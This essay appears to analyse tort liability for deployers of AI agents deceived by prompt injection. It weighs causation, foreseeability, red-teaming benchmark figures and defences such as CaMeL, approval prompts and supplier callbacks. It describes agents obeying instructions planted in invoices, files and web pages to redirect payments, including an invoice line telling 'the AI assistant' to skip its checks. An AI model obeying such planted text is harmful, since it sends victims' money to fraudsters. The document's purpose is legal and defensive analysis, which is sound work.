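Suppose a court has found the deployer careless for letting an email alone change a supplier's bank details. The deployer can still argue that the fraudster's crime was a superseding cause. In older decisions, courts often accepted such arguments because they thought a deliberate wrong ended the responsibility of anyone who had merely made it possible. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the argument is much less likely to succeed.

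Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing or permits it. Under section 34, when harm also has another cause, such as a storm or an independent person's act, the careless party remains liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Together, the two sections mean that a crime does not relieve a party of liability if the party was careless because it exposed others to that crime. A building manager who carelessly leaves the front door unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because preventing burglary is the main reason to lock the door.

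A court applying section 34 to the redirected invoice would compare what happened with the risk that made the deployer careless. Letting an email alone change bank details is careless because someone may send false details, and someone did. The deployer therefore remains liable, and the result is the same for the crude fake, the imitated thread and the hijacked mailbox.

The doctrine still protects a deployer whose carelessness was of a different kind. Suppose the deployer releases a badly tested update that crashes the product for a day. The wholesaler's clerk pays the day's invoices by hand and falls for a forged email that the product would have caught. The crash is a factual cause of the loss, because without it the clerk would not have been paying invoices. But releasing the update was careless mainly because it risked late payments and lost work, so a court could reasonably decide that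 the deployer is not liable for the fraud.

Section 19 concerns conduct that adds to the danger. Without such conduct, a person usually has no duty to protect a stranger from a criminal unless there is some other basis for one, such as a special relationship. The deployer created an opportunity for fraud by letting software redirect payments based on an email. A developer that supplied a general-purpose model could argue that it created no such opportunity, though that argument would be weak if the model readily obeyed orders hidden in invoices.

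Both sections come from the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, so a court would apply them to stolen money only by analogy. The separate rule on pure economic loss also still applies. The EU's directive is more explicit: for the harms it covers, a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

A deployer might instead argue that the agent's own decision to pay broke the link between the deployer's carelessness and the loss. Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018) describes a similar argument by an insurer against Medidata, whose employees had sent money to fraudsters after receiving spoofed emails. The insurer said that the employees' own actions separated the emails from the loss, but the appeal court disagreed because the employees believed they were acting for a senior colleague. The case was about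 the wording of an insurance policy, but its reasoning also fits a deceived agent, since an act that somebody was tricked into is hard to treat as an independent cause. In California, section 1714.46 would in any case stop the deployer from pleading that the AI system had acted autonomously.

None of this lessens the fraudster's guilt. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, lists prompt injection by third parties among the ways an AI agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. Krook is writing about criminal law, where many offences require a guilty mind. Negligence requires only a lack of care, so a company can be liable for leaving its agent open to attack by a criminal the police never find.

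### New techniques and familiar kinds of attack

Under Section 34, the parties can still argue about how to describe the risk. Bankr could say that nobody would expect a thief to pass a payment request in Morse code through another company's chatbot. The victim could say that a stranger's text caused an agent to send money, exactly what people had warned about for years. Both descriptions are accurate, but the theft sounds unforeseeable in the first and almost routine in the second.

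*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues for the broader kind of description, at least when a judge decides whether a developer owed a duty of care. American courts may consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause. The judge decides duty, and the jury usually decides the other two. Courts in states such as Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Others, including New York's, examine the particular facts closely at that stage, and a judge may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

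Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who then dies. The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's proposal, courts that examine duty in this much detail would treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as a foreseeable category of harm. (Misalignment means the system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.) The family could then take the case to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote a result.

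The proposal rests on the idea that developers choose to make their systems hard to predict. They could build simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but prefer designs that perform better. Abungu therefore thinks it is unfair for developers to use this unpredictability as a defence. The same argument for prompt injection would be that developers chose models that process trusted instructions and strangers' text in one stream.

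That choice is more constrained than it sounds, because a decision tree can't read a supplier's email and work out what to do about it. Abungu accepts that the risks of these designs are inseparable from their benefits, but does not think this should excuse the companies that chose them. A simpler argument also supports this result for deceived agents, since developers have publicly acknowledged prompt injection as a lasting weakness and can hardly call it unforeseeable, whether or not they had a practical alternative.

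Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury and expressly excludes purely economic loss, reasoning that tort law has long protected people's bodies more than their money. The proposal could therefore cover a planted instruction that made a household agent turn on a stove and start a fire that burned someone, but not the redirected invoice. Extending it to payments would achieve little by itself, because fraud against a payment agent is already easy to foresee and the obstacle to the wholesaler's claim against the developer is the rule on pure economic loss.

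Abungu would also leave the rules on proximate cause as they are. Juries ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can still fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer who lost the argument about duty could therefore raise the novelty of the attack again when arguing proximate cause. By Abungu's account, Weil and Herbosch would also hold a developer liable where the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

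A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that criminals might invent 200 new techniques next year, each with a 1% chance of being used once against a given wholesaler and, if used, of costing it 40,000 dollars. Each technique on its own looks too unlikely to worry about. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them hits the wholesaler is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A filter designed for one technique would prevent an expected loss of only 400 dollars. The expected loss from all 200 techniques is 80,000 dollars, and a telephone call that exposed nine in ten of these frauds would prevent 72,000 dollars of it. A court that asked whether the deployer could have foreseen the particular technique would excuse the deployer every time for not calling, even though a loss of this kind was very likely.

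An attack's novelty matters when a court decides whether a particular precaution was reasonable. A deployer isn't careless for lacking a filter against a technique that nobody has described. But this excuse weakens quickly once the threat is known. Bile's side lost because its lawyer had known for two days about an attempt to divert the settlement, and a second theft through Grok would have been harder for Bankr to excuse than the first. In *Choice Escrow*, the bank's duty to offer better security grew as thieves' software improved.

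An entire class of attack can also be new. A company that released an agent before anyone had described prompt injection could reasonably have argued that it could not have foreseen planted instructions, but a company releasing one now cannot. That argument was never available for redirected invoices, because billing fraud is older than payment software.

The attacker's skill fully excuses the deployer only when the attack gets past every precaution that reasonable care required, as in the earlier example of a fraudster who had also taken over the supplier's telephone line. The deployer would then win because it had been careful, and would not need to argue that the crime was a superseding cause.

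## Can the sophistication of an attack be measured?

A graded benchmark, which compares an agent with its peers on attacks of equal difficulty, works only if someone can determine how difficult an attack was. The deployer will argue that the attack was highly sophisticated, the wholesaler will argue that it was a familiar trick, and the judge will need a way to decide between them. Five measures seem plausible, and each depends on different records.

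| Measure | Evidence a court would need | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts the attacker needed | Logs of failed attempts, including practice runs | Partly the deployer and developer, partly the attacker |
| The attacker's cost | Hours, tools and money spent | The attacker, though testers can estimate it |
| Access or inside knowledge | Login records, mail-server logs, the source of any quoted invoices | The supplier, the user and their email providers |
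| Whether the method was already public | Dated articles, security advisories and bug reports | Anyone, except for private reports to the developer |
| Whether a competent person would have been fooled | The message, and a test on people | The user has the message, and either side can pay for a test |

A useful measure of an attack's sophistication has to come from something other than how many agents it fools. Using that number would be simpler, but circular. If a whole industry neglected its defences and a crude fake fooled 60 agents in 100, the fake would count as sophisticated and its victims would lose their claims.

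### Counting attempts

Attempts are easiest to count in a laboratory. Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures in September 2026, in its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security firm Gray Swan ran one set of tests, using 37 scenarios and 1,804 planted instructions that had worked against several models. The agents wrote code, called tools or operated a computer through its screen, and the attacks tried to cause harm such as leaked data or unintended payments.

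An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, the lowest figure after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other models ran on their companies' public services, which may have had such safeguards.

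OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat succeeded against the GPT-5.6 model Sol. Average success rates against three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 2.94% to 3.77% when the attacks arrived in material that agents were processing. An expert witness who quoted only the chat figure would make the model look up to about 75 times safer than it was when processing such material.

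If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Older results show that this formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. The gap is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The number of attempts needed therefore depends on the attack, the model and the task together, and an expert can't calculate it from a single-attempt rate.

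The same model can be much more vulnerable in one task than in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% for 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

In a real fraud, the victim's logs would record only the attempts that reached the victim. A criminal who practised on their own subscription to the bookkeeping product might send the wholesaler only one message, and the attack would look effortless. The deployer might find the practice runs in its records, if it kept them and could identify the account. Re-running the fraudulent message would show how often it works, but not how long the attacker took to write it.

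### A stronger attacker on the same test

Anthropic's card also contains something close to a controlled experiment on attackers' skill. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves through trial and error. The firm trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test on the same 40 scenarios.

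The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. "Probes" are safeguards that inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. All three models reasoned in writing before they acted.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
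|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 resisted the older attacker far better than Fable 5.1 but did much worse against the stronger one. A deployer that chose Opus 5 would therefore look careful or careless depending on which attacker the expert used. This supports grading attacks before comparing agents, but it also shows how much the comparison depends on where someone draws the line between grades.

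The probes reduced the stronger attacker's per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but each of the 40 scenarios was still breached at least once in 200 attempts. The per-attempt reduction matters more to a firm that receives one planted instruction, while the result over 200 attempts matters more to a firm whose attacker can keep trying.

It is also unclear which agent the Fable 5.1 figures describe. Anthropic's system automatically passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An expert who tested Fable 5.1 alone would be testing a product that customers don't have.

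Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, with or without probes. In 110 browser environments, planted instructions succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also screen the agent's actions. But finding no successful attacks in 110 environments is statistically consistent with weaknesses in nearly 3% of similar ones. The browser attacks also came from testing against an older model and were not tailored to Fable 5.1.

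Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and research on defeating defences has generally found that fixed tests overstate resistance to attackers who adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The 90.93% in the table is for the same model, but in a different setting and against an attacker that had trained on the test.

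Anthropic regards the stronger Shade test as harsher than real life, because real attackers don't usually know the details of the system and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That reasoning is fair for an agent that a company has built for itself, but less reassuring for a bookkeeping product that criminals can subscribe to, since they could study it and practise attacks on their own accounts.

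These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card and describes the new model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. By 9 November the company had released another model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tests change too. The Decoder reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the September card gives 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A court would need results for the version running on the day of the loss, from a test whose contents both sides could examine.

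### Public red-teaming competitions

Many of the attacks in these benchmarks come from red-teaming competitions, in which members of the public try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran that year. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break their deployers' rules, for example by disclosing private data or making forbidden financial transactions. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000, or about one in thirty, succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

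Unlike incident reports, the competition counted failures as well as successes. But the one-in-thirty rate combines attempts by experts and beginners, and includes both early guesses and polished final versions. It is also weak evidence of what criminals do, since the entrants wanted to win a contest and could fail thousands of times without risking arrest.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of Gray Swan's later competitions, which was devoted to instructions planted in material such as emails, documents and code. This is much closer to the redirected invoice than a contest that also lets people type to the agent directly. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and of the British and American government institutes that test AI co-wrote the paper, so the results don't depend on a single developer's account of its own product.

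Benchmarks built from competition attacks also tend to make the targeted models look worse than others, because entrants tailor their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that were not targets in the competitions. A court comparing two agents would have to check whether either agent's model had been a target. Otherwise, a developer that had volunteered its model for public testing would seem careless next to one that had not.

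### Cost, access and publication

How difficult an attack is to carry out seems closer to what people mean by sophistication. Anthropic grades a related kind of attack, the jailbreak, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. Its scale includes how much human effort it takes to turn a technique into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A court could apply both criteria to planted instructions.

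Professional testers can record their effort. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against jailbreaks, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the labour would cost $7,400, which is a rough minimum for the cost of an attack on those tasks. It is harder to price an attack that has already succeeded, because a tester who has seen the successful message already knows what works.

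Development cost is also a poor guide to how often an attack will arrive. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it. If the email cost $7,400 to develop, the development cost is $7.40 per inbox. A deployer could truthfully describe the attack as expensive to develop, even though it was cheap enough to use against every small business in the country.

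Access is easier to prove, because login records can show that the fraudster wrote from inside the supplier's mailbox, without anyone having to guess how hard the fraudster worked. But access isn't always a sign of skill, since a criminal may have bought or guessed the password. The evidence may also be missing, as it was in *Schultz*.

The date a method was published may be the most practical measure of an attack's sophistication, since it can be established from documents that existed before the lawsuit. It also accounts for attacks that take great skill to invent but almost none to copy. Suppose researchers spend six months finding a way to make bookkeeping agents overwrite bank details. They publish it on 1 March, and the developer releases a repair on 1 April. A thief who used the method in February had to discover it or buy it from someone who had, while one who used it in March could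 follow the published description. A deployer attacked in May that had not installed the repair is in a weak position, however ingenious the original research was. The court should therefore judge the attack's sophistication as of the day of the loss.

However, the date a method was published does not show who knew about it privately before then. The researchers may have warned the developer in December, in which case the developer had notice long before the public did. Criminals may also have traded the method for months on closed forums. A claimant would need the developer's bug reports to prove that the researchers gave a warning, and may never be able to prove that criminals traded the method.

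### Skilled attacks by unskilled people

AI weakens the link between the skill of an attack and the skill of the attacker. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing emails written by humans and by AI in a study of 101 people. Phishing means sending deceptive messages that try to get people to click a link or reveal a secret, and spear phishing tailors them to the recipient. About 12% of recipients clicked the link in a generic phishing email, while 54% clicked when human experts wrote the email. The rate was also 54% when an AI system researched and wrote the email without human help, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

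The groups were small, so the difference between 54% and 56% isn't meaningful, but both are too far above 12% for that gap to be chance. By 2024, someone with no talent for deception could already produce messages about as effective as an expert's. Attacks on agents are also starting to require less skill. Shade learns its attacks through automated search, and TechRepublic describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that generates prompt injections for the company's own tests. Criminals don't have those particular tools, but nothing about the technique prevents them from using it.

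This creates a problem for any standard that requires less of agents as attacks become more polished. Producing the imitated thread used to take an hour of careful reading and a good sense of how the supplier's staff write. If a program can now do that work for a few cents, most fraudulent invoices will soon look like the imitated thread, and a deployer could claim leniency for failing to stop the most common fraud it faces. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, cheap imitation raises the probability of harm and therefore the amount a deployer should spend on any precaution that still works.

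### Whether a competent person would have been fooled

The remaining measure is the closest to the ordinary test for negligence, and field trials of phishing provide a baseline of sorts.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. About a third of the employees clicked on a dangerous link or attachment at least once. Some who clicked were sent to a page of training material, but it didn't make them more resistant. It seems to have made some of them more likely to fall for later emails, perhaps because they felt the company was looking after them.

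A larger randomised trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), also found that training did little. It followed more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who received training after a mistake had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on a supposed change to the organisation's holiday policy.

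A notice about holidays takes no special skill to write, but it worked because employees wanted to know what it said. The share of people a message fools therefore measures how well it suits its readers, which can be quite different from how hard it was to write. These trials also covered whole workforces, whereas a court would want to know about competent bookkeepers who handle invoices every day.

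The hospital employees' 31% and Fable 5.1's 0.1% measure different things, so they don't show that the agent is 300 times as careful as an employee. Employees failed by clicking a link, though many who click would stop before typing a password or sending money, whereas agents failed only by carrying out the harmful act. Some employees may also never have opened the email, while testers usually make sure that the agent reads the planted text.

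The attacks also differed. The employees received ordinary simulated lures, whereas the agents faced instructions that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models. Many of those instructions, like the crude fake, would never fool a bookkeeper, while a lure about holidays relies on a concern that agents don't have.

To compare bookkeepers and agents fairly, researchers would send both the same change-of-bank-details messages during ordinary work, allow one attempt each, and record who changed the account number without checking. This is feasible, but if bookkeepers failed 5% of the time and agents 3%, the trial would need about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual confidence level. The agent runs would take an afternoon, but it would be much harder to find 1,500 bookkeepers whose employers would allow a simulated fraud attempt.

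### Judging a deception after it has succeeded

Without a trial of that kind, judges and juries who already know about the fraud will have to imagine whether a competent person would have noticed it. People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it (hindsight bias).

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group saw parallel evidence, presented as a trial held after a flood. A majority of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, even though most of the first group had made the same choice. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

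An imitated thread is particularly easy to misjudge in this way. In court, the claimant's lawyer will show the false address in large type with the extra letter in red, and everyone will notice it. The bookkeeper or agent saw it in small, unmarked type among forty genuine messages.

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much, so a better remedy is evidence from people who don't know the outcome. An expert could mix the disputed message into a batch of real ones and ask a hundred bookkeepers to process them all. The expert should ask them to pay the invoices rather than look for fraud, because bookkeepers told to look for fraud will find more of it than they would at work, and the test will repeat the bias it was meant to avoid.

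Hindsight is less likely to distort answers to questions about access and publication, because a login record or a dated security advisory reads the same before and after a theft. People may still exaggerate how obvious it was that the advisory mattered.

### Grading the redirected invoice

The five measures rank the three versions of the redirected invoice in different orders. The hijacked mailbox ranks highest for access, and its message would fool almost any reader. But it ranks low for novelty, because criminals have been hijacking mailboxes to redirect payments for years, and it may have required only a stolen password. A person would rank the crude fake lowest on nearly every measure, but a new form of words that reliably takes control of one model might have taken thousands of attempts to find. To combine the measures into one score, a court would have to decide, without any evidence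 that could settle the question, how many hours of an attacker's work equal one stolen password.

The measures are more useful separately, as evidence about particular precautions. An address check could have helped only if the attacker did not control the supplier's real account. The date the attack method was published helps show whether a filter for it should have been in place. A blind test on bookkeepers shows whether it was reasonable to rely on somebody reading the message.

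## Failing to detect an attack or failing to limit its damage

A telephone call to the supplier works against every version of the redirected invoice because nobody has to notice anything odd about the message. Many security specialists conclude from this kind of safeguard that, since some deceptions will always succeed, limiting what a deceived agent can do matters most. A court that agreed would focus less on whether the agent should have spotted the fraud and more on why it could transfer 40,000 dollars on the basis of one email.

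David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice to businesses. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. He doubts that anyone can fully remove this weakness from a language model, so he tells designers to assume that an attacker who plants an instruction can do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He says the main protection should be deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule even when the model has been deceived. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

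Companies in the field have told the US government much the same. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a question from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about how to secure agents. Perplexity (which makes an AI browser), the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Security firms benefit from recommending more security, but Perplexity would have to build the extra layer into its own product.

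### Permissions, limits and approved recipients

David C quotes a rule from a discussion on X that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier may ask the wholesaler to change an account number but can't make the change itself. Under this rule, an agent that had just read the supplier's email couldn't make it either, which would stop all three versions of the fraud. However, much of an agent's value comes from reading what outsiders send and acting on it. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

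Narrower controls preserve more of that value. In its account of the Grok theft, CryptoSlate recommends separate modes for reading and spending, a list of approved recipients, and a spending limit that resets each session. The model could propose a transfer, but code outside it would check the recipient, amount and timing, and block anything unusual or refer it to a person.

A spending limit would do little to protect the wholesaler, because any limit that allowed the legitimate 40,000-dollar payment would also allow the diverted one. It would help only if a criminal diverted payments on several invoices at once.

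A list of approved account numbers works much better, provided the agent can't edit the list. But every genuine change of bank details then has to wait for a person, and handling those changes is one of the jobs the wholesaler bought the product to do.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

In 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a more ambitious safeguard called CaMeL, which splits the agent's work between two models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the emails or invoices. It writes a short program, for example to fetch today's invoices, find the amount and account number on each, and pay them. A second, "quarantined" model reads the invoices and fills in the values, but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks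 where each value came from, and before each tool call it can apply a policy, such as refusing to pay an account number taken from an email.

The crude fake invoice contains an instruction for "the AI assistant" to skip its checks. Under CaMeL, the planning model never sees that instruction, and nothing in an invoice can add a step to the program the model has already written.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents running on five different models, with 949 attacked tasks per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, so a deployer using GPT-5.5 would have had fewer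 tasks completed with no measurable security gain, at least against the attacks in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attackers have breached every leading model tested at large scale.

The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In one, an agent read a web page containing a planted order and included the text in its instructions to a messaging agent, which obeyed the order. A deployer that connects two protected agents can't assume the pair is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues eliminated these failures by sending outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner never reads. This reduced completed work by about a further three points.

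Those tests ran CaMeL with no policies on what data could go into a tool call. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on sixteen banking tasks, three times each, with and without such policies. With GPT-5.2 and no attacker, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. Their own system, Randori, completed 36 with its checks always on. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, but Garby and colleagues attribute CaMeL's drop to policies so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

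Randori's planner can declare, before the agent reads anything from outside, that it will trust certain data. This lets Randori complete more honest tasks but also exposes it to a particular kind of attack. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both involved the same request, to read a text file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the declaration, Randori blocks this attack. The same kind of payment attack defeated the original CaMeL, whose designers place such attacks outside the threats they set out to stop.

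The redirected invoice is almost the same request. The wholesaler wants the agent to pay suppliers according to what they send, and the fraudster supplies a false account number without changing that goal. Separating the two models stops the order to the assistant in the crude fake. Only a policy on emailed account numbers would help against the imitated thread and the hijacked mailbox, but it would also block honest changes until somebody confirms them.

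A well-known design can also provide little protection once it is adapted. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for planted instructions, tested a simplified CaMeL-style control and another privilege control, Progent, both adapted for agents that type commands into a computer. Neither measurably reduced the success of attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they give a court reason to ask what a deployer's version of CaMeL blocked, not just whether the deployer had one.

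### Approval fatigue

If the agent can't be trusted with a risky step, it can ask the user for approval, as Yao's standard would require before any large payment. But people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

Users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

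Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with that check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the testers became less careful as they saw more prompts. The automated check is also a kind of detector, though it mainly examines what the agent is about to do. It might well miss the hijacked mailbox, because paying a regular supplier's invoice looks normal.

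Users also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear, with some reports falling into both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A deployer therefore has a weak case if it offers many quick approvals as proof of informed consent.

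Better permission prompts help, though they take longer to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse twelve actions each, half of them unsafe. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

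| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so most of the demonstrated benefit came from giving people the facts at all. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half the actions they saw were unsafe, whereas a bookkeeper might approve hundreds of honest changes before seeing a fraudulent one, and would probably be less alert.

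This suggests that the bookkeeping product should interrupt people rarely and for a good reason. If the wholesaler has to approve every payment, it will soon approve them without checking them. It is more likely to read a prompt that appears only when an account number changes.

### The redirected invoice under the Hand formula

The Hand formula lets a court compare detection with damage limitation on the same terms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the wholesaler's expected loss from redirected invoices is 20,000 dollars a year, or one 40,000-dollar fraud every two years. The deployer could spend 9,000 dollars a year on a better detector that stops every crude fake and half of the skilled ones (the imitated threads). Alternatively, it could have someone call the supplier, on a number already on file, before any new bank details take effect. At 15 dollars a call and 400 changes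 a year, the calls would cost 6,000 dollars a year and stop nine in ten frauds of each kind.

| | Crude fakes | Imitated threads | Hijacked mailboxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss the detector prevents | $2,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Loss the calls prevent | $1,800 | $7,200 | $9,000 | $18,000 |

Omitting the detector is reasonable because it costs 9,000 dollars and prevents 6,000 dollars of loss, but omitting the calls is careless because they cost 6,000 dollars and prevent 18,000 dollars of loss.

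The court should count all the losses that calls would have prevented across the three grades of fake, even if the fake in the case was crude. The deployer might object that calls cost 6,000 dollars and prevent only 1,800 dollars of loss from crude fakes, but the same calls also guard against the other two grades. Leaving out the calls is therefore careless however good the fake was.

Having already bought a detector would not excuse the deployer for omitting the calls either. With the detector running, the expected loss is still 14,000 dollars, of which the calls would prevent 12,600. If the calls were already in place instead, the remaining expected loss would be 2,000 dollars, and adding the detector would prevent only about 600 of it.

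The result holds even if the figures contain fairly large errors. The calls would be worth making even if they stopped only a third of the frauds. The result is less secure for the detector, which would pay for itself if its price fell below 6,000 dollars and the deployer had no better precaution.

The burden of a precaution includes lost usefulness as well as its price. Suppose the agent saves the wholesaler 60,000 dollars a year in clerks' time. If a strict design reduced the agent's completed work as much as CaMeL's policies did with GPT-5.2, from 32 runs to 18, the wholesaler would lose about 26,000 dollars of that saving. That loss is more than the expected loss from fraud, so a deployer could reasonably leave the design out, even if it stopped more attacks than a telephone call would.

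Courts should still consider detection. Limiting damage works well for payments because bank details rarely change and someone outside the conversation can confirm a change. An agent that answers employees' questions from a company's files, as Microsoft's Copilot did in the EchoLeak case, has no supplier to call. The company could stop the agent from reading confidential files, but it may have bought the agent to read them. For such an agent, a court may have to judge how good the detection was.

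David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a business that logs failed tool calls may detect one early. He is much less keen on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Litigants won't have such exact figures, so courts will also look at what other businesses do. The leading American case on the limits of this evidence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that had no radio receivers and so missed warnings of an approaching storm. Although only some tug crews carried receivers, Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the owners negligent. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

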